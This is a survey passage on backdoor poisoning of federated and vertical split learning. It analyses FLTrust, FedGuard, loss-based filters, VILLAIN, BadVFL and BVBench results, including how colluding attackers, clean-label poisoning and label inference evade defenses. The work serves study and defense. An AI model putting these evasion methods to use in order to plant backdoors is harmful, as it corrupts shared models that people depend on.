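An attacker can strengthen a backdoor by making each malicious update deviate more or by sending more malicious updates, and the two have opposite effects on detection. If $h$ is the average honest update and $a$ the average malicious one, plain averaging of $n$ updates gives

$$\frac{(n-m)h + ma}{n} = h + \frac{m}{n}(a-h)$$

The attackers therefore shift the average by $(m/n)\,\delta$. Suppose they need a shift of 0.5 in a round with 20 clients.

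| Malicious clients | Deviation needed | Distance of malicious average from overall average | Distance of honest average from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A single attacker's update must lie 19 times as far from the overall average as the honest average does. With eight attackers, the ratio is only 1.5, because each needs a smaller deviation and together they pull the overall average towards themselves. A filter that easily catches the lone attacker may be unable to tell the eight from honest clients with unusual data.

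An attacker with more clients can also reduce the local poisoning rate. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, four attackers each using a quarter of the local rate did better than one using the full rate.

The formula may also explain why norm clipping with fine-tuning failed only with four attackers in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. Clipping limits how much each attacker can shift the model, but the total shift grows with the number of attackers until fine-tuning can no longer undo it. The threshold $\delta_2$ cannot depend on the repair method alone, because the same deviation does more damage when more clients send it.

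Defenses that flag similar clients are an exception, because several attackers with the same goal may be easier to detect than one. FeRA, for example, checks whether a client's model closely resembles another's. This helps only when the server selects several attackers in the same round, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dao and colleagues, it selected an average of one malicious client per round. The light attack's ASR there was 86.5% against FoolsGold, higher than against plain averaging.

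## Defenses that rely on trusted data or model behavior

A server can avoid depending on an honest majority by judging each update against something the attackers do not control, such as a small set of clean data it collected itself. That reference stays the same even if 90 of 100 clients are malicious. But malicious updates that pass the test still enter the average, and the damage increases with their number.

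### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed an early and influential defense of this kind. The server needs a root dataset, a small set of clean, labeled examples (100 by default). Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server trains the current global model on the root dataset, just as a client would, to get a reference update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score $s_i$. The score is the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative.
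3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the first important for the ordinary task and the second for the backdoor, and the reference update is (1, 0).

| | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
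|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | (2.4, −0.7) | 2.5 | 0.96 | (0.96, −0.28) |
| Malicious client | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.80) |

Plain averaging gives (4.2, 3.65), a large step towards the backdoor. FLTrust gives about (0.82, 0.14). Most of the improvement comes from rescaling, which alone would cut the second coordinate from 3.65 to 0.26. The attacker's update (6, 8) keeps 38% of the weight because it partly agrees with the reference, whereas (−6, 8) would have scored zero. With nine such attackers and one honest client, the step becomes (0.65, 0.64).

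In the original tests of FLTrust, 20% of clients were malicious and scaled up their updates, as in model replacement. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3% on all six datasets. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an ASR of 2% and a clean accuracy of 82%, while the ASR was 96% under both the median and the trimmed mean. When Cao and colleagues raised the malicious share to 95% on handwritten digits, ASR stayed near zero and clean accuracy remained high.

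The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because rescaling cancels the amplification this attack relies on. Cao and colleagues also designed attacks tailored to FLTrust, but these were untargeted attacks, which tried to lower overall accuracy and planted no backdoor. FLTrust stayed accurate against them on every dataset with at least 40% of clients malicious.

FLTrust also has a proof that bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one for any number of malicious clients. Like CRFL's proof, it does not cover ordinary neural networks. It also requires root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of model parameters to root examples, so the bound is weak for a large model with only 100 root examples.

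### How malicious clients keep some trust

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested FLTrust against attackers who did not scale their updates. Ten clients trained only the last layer of an image model to recognize sketches. Malicious clients put a trigger on 20% of their training images. The server kept 1,000 clean images from an earlier stage of training as its root dataset.

| Malicious clients | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, FLTrust | Clean accuracy, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, plain averaging | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
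|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 97.6% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 97.5% | 34% | 18% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 97.5% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust never gave a client a score of zero. The malicious clients trained mostly on clean images, so their updates were mostly similar to the reference. With five attackers, ASR rose from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten of the 50 rounds, which suggests FLTrust was slowing the backdoor rather than stopping it.

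If $m$ attackers have an average trust score of $s_M$ and $h$ honest clients have an average of $s_H$, the attackers' share of the weight is roughly

$$\frac{m\,s_M}{m\,s_M + h\,s_H}$$

With five attackers, the scores were 0.159 for attackers and 0.429 for honest clients, so attackers held 27% of the total score. With nine attackers and the same scores, they would hold 77%. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test any share of attackers between 50% and 100%, the range where a defense that needs no honest majority should be most useful. The frozen layers also made the attack harder, since plain averaging reached an ASR of only 55% even when every client was malicious.

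FLTrust did far worse in *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026). Ten clients trained models to classify network traffic, and the trigger added a fixed amount to some input features so that an attack would pass as benign. With one malicious client, ASR was 84% under plain averaging and 67% under FLTrust. With two to four malicious clients, ASR was at least 98% under FLTrust, no better than under plain averaging. RepGuard, the paper's own defense, compares each client's internal features, predictions and accuracy on clean data with those of a reference model. It kept ASR between 49% and 75%.

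In both studies, the root data did not overlap with the clients' data, so overlap cannot explain the difference. The strength of the trigger probably matters more. When Tusar and Sazid added only 0.5 to the features, ASR was 40% with plain averaging, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. When they added 2 or more, it was close to 100% with all three. A strong trigger is easy to learn, so even the small malicious influence that gets past the defense may be enough to implant the backdoor.

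In another test with a strong trigger, some malicious updates were also designed to damage the model's ordinary performance. FLTrust raised clean accuracy from 74% to 91%, but ASR was still 93%, compared with 95% under plain averaging. On a second network-traffic dataset, however, FLTrust cut ASR from nearly 100% to 59%.

### Judging a model by its loss

A server with clean data can also test each client's model directly. In the loss-based clustering method of Kritharakis and colleagues, all clients take part in every round, and the server does the following:

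1. It measures the loss of each client's model on its trusted data.
2. It sorts the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering, which starts from the lowest and highest loss and assigns each of the others to the nearer group.
3. It averages the models in the low-loss group and discards the rest.

If five models have losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 1.90 and 2.10, the server keeps the first three. This does not require knowing how many clients are malicious.

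The largest malicious share tested was 50%, or five of ten clients. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or added noise. None planted a backdoor, so there is no ASR. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 65% under all three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack. Under plain averaging, it fell to 32%, 2% and 12%. All clients had similar data, and the server's trusted set was about as large as one client's.

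The argument that one honest client is enough is simplest if the server keeps only the model $x$ with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true average loss on ordinary data and $f_S$ the loss on the server's data, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $x_i$ is client $i$'s model, then

$$f(x) \;\le\; f_S(x) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f_S(x_i) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f(x_i) + 2\delta$$

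The middle step works because the lowest loss among all the models cannot exceed the average loss of the honest ones. The chosen model is therefore nearly as good on ordinary data as the average honest model, whatever the attackers send.

A backdoored model can meet this condition too, because the server's data contains no triggers. Suppose two honest models have losses of 0.30 and 0.34, and eight backdoored models each have a loss of 0.31. The clustering step puts the honest model with a loss of 0.34 in the high-loss group, so the server discards it and averages the other honest model with the eight backdoored ones.

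In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) replaced the clustering step. Their server starts with the model that has the lowest loss on its trusted data, then keeps adding the next-lowest to the average as long as the average's loss on that data falls. They reason that a malicious model that beats an honest one on this data can do only "little damage". That is plausible for the label flipping and noise they tested, but wrong for backdoors, which they did not test.

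When eight of ten clients flipped labels and the clients' data was moderately uneven, clean accuracy was 52% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on handwritten digits. With strongly uneven data, it fell to 17% and 68%. Under that same strong unevenness, noise from only three attackers reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. When each honest client has seen only a few classes, its model also does badly on the server's data, so a low loss no longer distinguishes honest clients from malicious ones.

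Tusar and Sazid's experiments show how much knowing the trigger helps a server defend against backdoors. They gave one version of RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger, which it added to clean samples to check which models changed their predictions. ASR fell from 49% to 12%, with no loss of performance on the ordinary task. A real server would have to guess the trigger, and clean accuracy is a poor substitute for testing with it. In the sketch experiment, clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, or about one image in a root dataset of 100, as ASR under FLTrust rose from 0.5% to 50%.

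### FedGuard and confidence on planted examples

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes every client train on a few examples the server chooses. The idea comes from membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and Jiang and colleagues expect poisoning to reduce that confidence.

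Before federated training begins, the server prepares a detector:

1. It collects a tiny clean seed dataset and copies it many times to form a public dataset.
2. It trains 100 shadow models on the public dataset. Some imitate honest clients, while others imitate clients that carry out known attacks.
3. It picks one of the honest shadow models as a reference and measures how far the predictions of the others differ from it.
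4. It trains a classifier, a support vector machine, to tell honest from malicious models by these differences.

During federated training, the server sends the seed examples to every client, and each client trains on copies of them together with its private data. The server runs each returned model on the public dataset, applies the detector and averages only the models that pass. If none pass, it uses the model closest to the reference.

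The detector uses two measures. For $N$ examples and $L$ classes, let $C^i$ be the list of probabilities that the client's model gives for example $i$, $R^i$ the reference model's list, and $l_i$ the correct class. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert C^i - R^i\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{TCD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|C^i[l_i] - R^i[l_i]\right|$$

If the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every example and the client's model gives it 0.60, the second measure is 0.39.

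FedGuard was tested with up to 90% malicious clients, or 27 of 30. With very uneven data, its clean accuracy was 93% on handwritten digits, 84% on clothing and 87% on traffic signs, compared with 97%, 86% and 99% for plain averaging without any attack. The paper doesn't report ASR. The 27 malicious clients used seven kinds of attack, and only one of these was a backdoor. If the attacks were split evenly, about four of the 30 clients, or 13%, would have used the backdoor. The other attacks included random parameters and reversed updates, which are much easier to notice than a backdoor.

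In a smaller test with one honest client and seven malicious ones, each using a different attack, FedGuard accepted no malicious clients in ten rounds and reached 85% clean accuracy. FLTrust also rejected the one client that used a backdoor attack every time, but it accepted some of the other malicious clients. That client altered half of its data, so the test suggests that FedGuard can detect a single heavy backdoor attacker, but not whether it can detect seven clients that plant the same backdoor by each altering a smaller share of their data.

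Malicious clients can also adapt easily. They receive the seed examples, so they can train on them correctly and put the trigger only on other data. Their models should then remain confident on the seed examples, as long as the backdoor does little harm to ordinary predictions. Jiang and colleagues did not test this attack.

Their comparison also puts FLTrust at a disadvantage. The seed dataset was 0.01% of the full dataset, or about seven images for handwritten digits, too few to cover all ten classes. FLTrust had to use a root dataset of the same size, although its designers used 100 examples. Its clean accuracy was only 27% with very uneven data, so the result reflects the tiny root dataset more than the performance of FLTrust as designed.

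### Checking clients when their signals overlap

In over-the-air federated learning, wireless devices transmit their updates at the same time, and the radio signals add up on the way to the server. This saves bandwidth, but the server receives only the sum. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, designed a two-stage defense for this setting:

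1. Each client calculates a few statistics about its own update, such as its length and how much of it falls in the largest 1% of parameter changes. The server combines these into a trust score.
2. The half of the clients with the highest scores transmit together. The next 30% upload their updates separately, and the server excludes the remaining 20%.
3. The server compares each separate upload with the trusted half's average, one layer of the network at a time. It accepts a client if at least 60% of the layers look normal.
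4. The server also counts how often it has accepted each client, and later removes clients whose count is unusually low.

In the main tests, six of 20 clients (30%) were malicious. The table gives the range across four backdoor attacks.

| Task | ASR, no defense | ASR, two-stage defense | Clean accuracy, two-stage defense | Clean accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77–96% | 9–11% | 76–78% | 77% |
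| News articles | 68–100% | 18–24% | 85–88% | 90% |
| Radio signals | 70–100% | 10–13% | 78–79% | 80% |

These ASRs are close to or below chance, which Ma and colleagues put at 10%, 25% and 9%. When the researchers checked whole updates instead of checking layer by layer, Neurotoxin's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 11% to 62%.

Ma and colleagues then increased the number of malicious clients. The attack success rate (ASR) rose noticeably only when that number was very large, and it approached 100% only when almost all clients were malicious. They call this last case unrealistic, since any attack would be expected to succeed under those conditions.

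That is fair for almost total control, but a malicious majority can still be realistic. Jiang and colleagues justify testing with 90% malicious clients by citing a claim that over 90% of registered accounts on some mobile systems may be compromised. Random selection can also give a minority of attackers a large share of a round. If 40% of the pool is malicious, attackers make up at least half of the clients in 37% of ten-client rounds, but nine or more of the ten in only 0.17%. The range between half and nearly all clients being malicious therefore matters most in practice.

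The two-stage defense also depends more on an honest majority than FLTrust does, because its reference is an average of clients' updates rather than an update from clean data. If 15 of 20 clients are malicious, only five are honest, so at least five of the ten in the trusted half must be malicious. The defense also assumes that clients report the true statistics of their updates. A client that reports false statistics might join the trusted half, where the server never inspects individual updates.

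### What trusted data costs

The server first has to obtain clean data. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label a few digits, and note that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a dataset. In the sketch experiment, the server reused images from its own earlier training. Clean data is easy to get for common images or text but harder for medical records or bank transactions. Dao and colleagues object that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees central to federated learning. The objection seems too strong when employees volunteer the data, but it applies if the server can get representative examples only by asking clients for their private records. An insider or a poisoned website could also corrupt the root dataset, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may then fail.

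The trusted data must be both clean and similar enough to the clients' data. In most of their tests, Cao and colleagues drew the root examples at random from the same data as the clients' examples, so the sample was almost ideal. They also tested root datasets that contained too many examples of one class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where an even mix would have 10% from each class.

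| Root data from one class | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, tailored untargeted attack | ASR / clean accuracy, backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% | 2% / 82% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% | 3% / 82% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% | 4% / 78% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% / 10% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate mismatch, but at 80% the model became useless even without an attack. The 0% ASR in the last row is not evidence that the defense worked, because a broken model rarely produces the output the attacker wants.

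All these defenses also require access to individual updates from at least some clients. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, removes that access. The server then cannot calculate FLTrust's cosines or lengths, or run each client's model on clean data as FedGuard and the loss-based methods require. Clients could calculate their own trust scores, but malicious clients could report false ones unless the system could verify them.

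Giving up secure aggregation reduces privacy, and Perifanis and Pavlidis measured this effect in their sketch experiment. From one client's update after a single training step on five sketches, the server could recover the complete set of labels, but the images it reconstructed looked like typical members of each class rather than the client's drawings. When the server saw only the combined update of five or ten clients, it recovered 75% of the label counts, less than the 80% it would have got by assuming an even mix of labels.

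DiverseFL, a scheme that Jiang and colleagues describe, offers a compromise using protected hardware. Each client uploads a few representative samples in advance to a secure area on the server, which uses them to guide its checks of client updates. This could help with clients whose data is unusual, but the clients choose the samples, so a malicious client could influence the standard used to judge its own updates.

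## How little poison a backdoor needs in split learning

Vertical split learning does not sample clients or average their updates. A malicious party takes part in every training step and every prediction, so there is none of the partial participation that greatly limits attacks in federated averaging. Only the other parties' features can dilute the attack, because the top model may rely on them instead.

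The attacker's main problem is that only the server has the labels. A malicious party can't relabel anything, so its attack has to be clean-label, and it must first work out which training samples belong to the target class. Putting the trigger on any other sample weakens the attack, because it trains the top model to associate the trigger with other labels.

### VILLAIN and BadVFL

Later papers often use two attacks from 2023, BadVFL and VILLAIN, for comparison. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a defense paper, cites BadVFL as an example of poisoning the attacker's own data and VILLAIN as an example of poisoning the embeddings that the attacker sends.

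Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, assume that the attacker knows one sample of the target class. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker infers which samples belong to the target class. It sends a sample's own embedding and notes the length of the gradient that comes back. The next time that sample comes up, it sends the embedding of the known target-class sample instead. If the first gradient was short and the second is not much longer, the swap has hardly raised the loss, so the sample probably belongs to the target class.
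2. The attacker adds a trigger to the embeddings of some of these samples. The trigger slightly raises some coordinates and lowers others. It uses the coordinates that vary most between samples, where a change is hardest to notice.
3. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to the embedding of any sample whose prediction it wants to change.

Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), in *BadVFL*, give the attacker a small labeled dataset, with 40 images in the case of CIFAR-10:

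1. The attacker trains a classifier on the embeddings of these images and uses it to guess the labels of the training samples.
2. It picks a source class and a target class. It then replaces some target-class samples with altered versions whose embeddings lie close to those of source-class images with the trigger. The top model learns to give such embeddings the target label.
3. After training, the attacker puts the trigger on source-class images.

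Label inference takes training time. In BadVFL's 100-round runs on CIFAR-10, an attacker who began poisoning after round 60 reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 85%. Starting after round 10 gave only 35%, because the label guesses were still poor, and starting after round 90 gave 37%, because too few rounds remained.

(Confusingly, *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), by Xuan, Chen and colleagues, presents a different attack with the same name. It infers labels from gradients.)

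### A limit set by the size of the target class

A clean-label attacker can run out of samples to poison. If the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of all samples and the attacker poisons a fraction $f$ of that class, then

$$\text{global poisoned share} = \pi f \le \pi$$

With ten balanced classes, $\pi$ is 10%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, which gives these figures:

| Global poisoned share | Share of the target class | Poisoned images on CIFAR-10 |
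|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 250 |
| 1% | 10% | 500 |
| 5% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 100% | 5,000 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker no longer sends any clean embedding of the target class and must poison samples from other classes to go higher. With 100 balanced classes, the attacker reaches this point at 1%.

The conversion depends on how each paper defines its rate. VILLAIN's rate is the share of poisoned embeddings among all the embeddings the attacker sends, while BadVFL's is a fraction of the target class. (One passage in the BadVFL paper describes replacing source-class samples instead, but the arithmetic is the same when classes are balanced.) On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's default rate of 1% and a BadVFL rate of 10% therefore both mean 500 poisoned images.

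At the 1% rate, with two parties that each held half the features, VILLAIN reached an ASR of 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and between 93% and 100% on five other datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Bai and colleagues varied the rate from 0.5% to 5% and report that ASR rose with the rate. The attack still worked at 0.5%, which is 5% of the target class in a balanced ten-class dataset, according to their report.

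Naseri and colleagues also used two parties and varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% of the target class. Each result lists the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy.

| Share of the target class | CIFAR-10: images poisoned | CIFAR-10: result | CIFAR-100: images poisoned | CIFAR-100: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 61% / 81% | 5 | 47% / 73% |
| 5% | 250 | 72% / 80% | 25 | 64% / 71% |
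| 10% | 500 | 85% / 77% | 50 | 78% / 70% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 93% / 70% | 250 | 84% / 60% |

Without an attack, clean accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. Naseri and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy under attack to the growing overlap between the source and target classes. That cannot be the whole explanation on CIFAR-100, where those two classes make up only 2% of the test images but accuracy fell by 14 points. In their formula for the attack, the attacker also adjusts its bottom model, which could affect every class. This adjustment could also explain how five poisoned images were enough for an ASR of 47%. If so, the number of poisoned samples understates what the attacker did.

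### Label guesses, trigger strength and the share of features

The accuracy of label inference can matter as much as the poisoning rate. Bai and colleagues combined their trigger with three older label inference methods, and tried a simpler trigger that overwrites part of the embedding with fixed values. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. Precision is the share of samples the attacker assigned to the target class that belonged to it.

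| Precision of label inference | ASR, VILLAIN's trigger | ASR, simpler trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 17% | 8% |
| 68% | 79% | 14% |
| 76% | 85% | 14% |
| 96% | 99% | 24% |

At 19% precision, about 95 of 500 poisoned images would belong to the target class, and the other 405 would teach the model to ignore the trigger. At 96% precision, ASR still depended almost entirely on the trigger. (VILLAIN's version also varied the trigger randomly during training, so its shape does not account for the whole difference.)

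A larger trigger can also make up for a small poisoning rate. When Bai and colleagues put the trigger on the images instead of the embeddings, enlarging it from 14 to 42 pixels raised ASR from 42% to 99% on ImageNette, a set of everyday photos. For BadVFL, placing the trigger on the most influential part of each image instead of a random part raised ASR from 62% to 85%. Choosing two classes with similar embeddings, such as dogs and cats, raised ASR about as much as doubling the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it raised ASR from 72% to 84% with 5% of the target class poisoned, while randomly chosen classes needed 10% to reach 85%.

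The attacker's share of the features matters too. In the next table, one attacker uses VILLAIN and all parties hold equal shares.

| Parties | Attacker's share of features | CIFAR-10: precision / ASR | CINIC-10: precision / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 96% / 99% | 93% / 99.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 91% / 99% | 91% / 85% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 72% / 66% | 71% / 59% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 65% / 24% | 63% / 37% |

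Poorer label inference explains only part of this decline. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker's share of the features fell from half to a sixteenth, label-inference precision fell only from 68% to 65%, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 24%. BadVFL still reached 77% ASR with one attacker among ten parties, but Naseri and colleagues had raised the poisoning rate to 20% of the target class, chosen similar classes and trained for longer.

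Colluding parties can pool their features. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, tested five attackers among ten parties, with a poisoning budget of 1% on most datasets. The attackers infer labels from their own features and a few labeled samples, without using the server's gradients, and then vote on which samples to poison. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 94%, compared with 67% for a version of VILLAIN that the researchers adapted to several attackers. Without the vote, ASR on images of clothing fell from 79% to 25%, because the attackers often poisoned different samples and the model was trained on only fragments of the trigger.

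The number of poisoned training samples can even be zero. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one party trains honestly and records its embeddings. At prediction time, that party takes the center of the embeddings it believes belong to the target class, multiplies it by a constant to outweigh the other parties, adds some noise and sends the result. With four parties and one labeled sample per class, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 32 parties, it still succeeded 54% of the time on CINIC-10.

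The attack doesn't alter that model, so "backdoor" is a doubtful name for it. But the attack shows how much a party can achieve just by controlling part of the input.

### Nine attacks under one configuration

Each attack's designers chose the settings for these published results. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks with the same training procedure but mostly keeps each attack's default settings. It uses CIFAR-10, which experimenters split artificially between two parties, and five datasets that have natural divisions between parties.

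BVBench also calculates ASR differently, including test inputs from the target class and averaging over every choice of target. A model's prediction for an input matches exactly one of the $C$ possible targets, so a trigger with no effect scores $1/C$. The table includes this no-effect score. BackSplitVFL, LMP, PMP, HijackVFL and VILLAIN put the trigger in the embeddings, and the other four put it in the input features.

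| | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Classes | 10 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No-effect level | 10% | 25% | 6% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| BackSplitVFL | 88% | 100% | 72% | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| LMP | 92% | 69% | 36% | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PMP | 50% | 30% | 42% | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| HijackVFL | 64% | 39% | 8% | 29% | 90% | 96% |
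| VILLAIN | 10% | 15% | 0% | 26% | 41% | 55% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15% | 8% | 5% | 20% | 37% | 50% |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | 57% | 26% | 7% | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| LFBA | 26% | 21% | 8% | 78% | 95% | 98% |
| BAEVFL | 68% | 28% | 6% | 28% | 33% | 70% |

Many of these results are far below the published ones, which often exceeded 80% on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack performs well consistently. That seems too harsh on BackSplitVFL, which reached at least 72% on every dataset. However, it needs several labeled samples of the target class, and on Satellite it lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 57%. (BVBench measures accuracy by an F1 score that gives every class equal weight.)

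The new ASR definition may explain much of BadVFL's drop. Naseri and colleagues measured success on one source class, while BVBench averages over all source classes. On CIFAR-10, an attack that worked on 85% of one source class and on nothing else would score about 18%, close to the measured 15%.

Success also depended on the target class. On Satellite, almost every attack did best when it targeted the largest class. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four classes at once, it reached 100% success on the largest and failed completely on the other three. A larger class gives a clean-label attacker more samples to poison, which may partly explain the difference. A percentage budget also allows few poisoned samples when the dataset is small. Satellite has 3,927 samples, so a 1% rate allows at most 39, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10.

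BVBench also tested how LFBA depends on its label guesses. On Vehicle, reducing label quality by 20% could lower ASR by more than 25%, but on Satellite LFBA failed even with perfect labels. Some results were unstable. BAEVFL's ASR on Vehicle fell from 100% to 0% after one more pass over the data, then returned to 100% two passes later.

Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that none of the nine attacks is feasible in practice because a real party would have no labeled samples and might not even know how many classes there are. Liu and colleagues consider a few labeled samples realistic, since the parties agree on a training goal and typically share some examples beforehand. Which view is right probably depends on the collaboration. A company that supplies health data to an insurer can guess what the model predicts, but a supplier of obscure features may not be able to.

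### Why VILLAIN's results differ so much

VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99% in the original paper, 67% in Lee and colleagues' comparison, 10% in BVBench and 8% in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The number of parties cannot explain the gap between the original paper and BVBench, since both used two. Nor can the choice of target class, because Bai and colleagues also attacked every class. The training setup did change:

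| | Original | BVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom model | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
| Layers in the top model | 3 | 2 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | SGD, 0.01 | Adam, 0.001 |
| Length of each embedding | 64 | 512 |

BVBench does not test which of these differences matters. Failed label inference is a likely cause. VILLAIN starts comparing gradients only after several passes over the data, but Zhao and colleagues found that gradients reveal the classes only early in training. In Liu and colleagues' runs with four parties, label inference was right only 21% of the time and the ASR was 8%, roughly what the original paper's results at 19% precision would suggest. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that label inference is the problem. When the server added a tiny amount of noise to its gradients, VILLAIN's ASR on handwritten digits fell from 53% to 0.7%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

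VILLAIN also did unusual damage in BVBench, reducing clean accuracy on KUHAR from 63% to 12%. A drop that large is hard to attribute to triggers on 1% of embeddings. The swaps used for label inference, or the higher learning rate that VILLAIN's attacker uses before the attack, may have disrupted training. The trigger may also have been too weak for the longer embeddings, since 32 coordinates make up half of an embedding of length 64 but only 6% of one of length 512.

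The original 99% therefore applies to an attacker whose settings suit the system, while BVBench's 10% applies to one who uses the same settings on a different system. A real attacker could adjust its trigger and thresholds, but it could not choose the server's model or optimizer, and it could not easily check during training whether the backdoor was working.

### Suppressing an attack without recovering the answer

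Weak attacks are not evidence that the defenses work. BVBench tested eight defenses. Four are specific to vertical federated learning (VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD and GBD) and rely on clean reference embeddings, which a real server may not have. The other four are general measures that alter gradients or embeddings.

The server cannot exclude a suspicious party, because prediction needs every party's embedding. A useful defense should therefore also recover the correct answer when the trigger is present. The table lists clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy on triggered inputs, in that order, each averaged over all attacks and target classes.

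| Defense | Vehicle (3 classes) | NUSWIDE (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% / 74% / 36% | 78% / 83% / 49% |
| VFLIP | 22% / 34% / 21% | 42% / 50% / 42% |
| VFLMonitor | 63% / 29% / 32% | 77% / 60% / 73% |
| UBD | 83% / 72% / 32% | 77% / 72% / 59% |
| GBD | 81% / 38% / 32% | 74% / 72% / 48% |
| Gradient pruning | 85% / 67% / 40% | 79% / 79% / 53% |
| Gradient noise | 83% / 57% / 54% | 76% / 54% / 72% |
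| Embedding normalization | 85% / 74% / 43% | 77% / 54% / 68% |
| Embedding dropout | 85% / 75% / 42% | 79% / 78% / 55% |

VFLIP's low ASRs are misleading because the model had also become nearly useless on clean inputs. The ASRs are almost exactly the no-effect levels of 33% and 50%. On KUHAR, VFLIP reduced ASR from 20% to 6%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 63% to 0.3%. Its protection also varied by target class. On Satellite, it held ASR below 10% for three classes but raised it for the largest.

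GBD shows the recovery problem most clearly. On Vehicle, it brought ASR close to the no-effect level and kept clean accuracy at 81%, but the model classified only 32% of triggered inputs correctly, fewer than with no defense.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defense restores correct predictions, but on NUSWIDE, VFLMonitor and gradient noise each came within 5 points of their clean accuracy. NUSWIDE has only two classes, so if a defense keeps an input from outside the target class from being classified as the target, the prediction must be correct. With three or more classes, the prediction can still be wrong. Gradient noise reduced clean accuracy on the heart recordings of PTB-XL from 42% to 14%.

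## Which split learning defenses hold as the poisoning rate rises

BVBench ran its attacks mostly at their default settings, so it provides little evidence of how defenses perform at higher poisoning rates. Most of the evidence on this comes from papers that introduce a new defense and compare it with older ones. The figures for the older defenses deserve some caution, because the designers of those defenses did not choose the settings.

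### Pruning, noise and rules borrowed from federated learning

Several general-purpose defenses work on vertical split learning without changing how the parties train. Pruning sets some of the top model's weights to zero after training. Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the weights to find the most sensitive ones, then removes them. The server can also add random noise to the embeddings, or clip the gradients and add noise to them during training.

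Dou and colleagues tested older defenses, including pruning, on CIFAR-10 with one malicious party among four. At their default poisoning rate of 1% of all embeddings, pruning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% to 69%, depending on the attack. As they raised the rate from 0.5% to 10%, ASR rose steadily under all the older defenses, and under pruning it passed 95% at a rate of 3%. Pruning probably works poorly because the trigger relies on the same weights as the ordinary task. The VILLAIN attack, for example, places its trigger on the embedding coordinates that vary most, which the top model needs to tell the classes apart.

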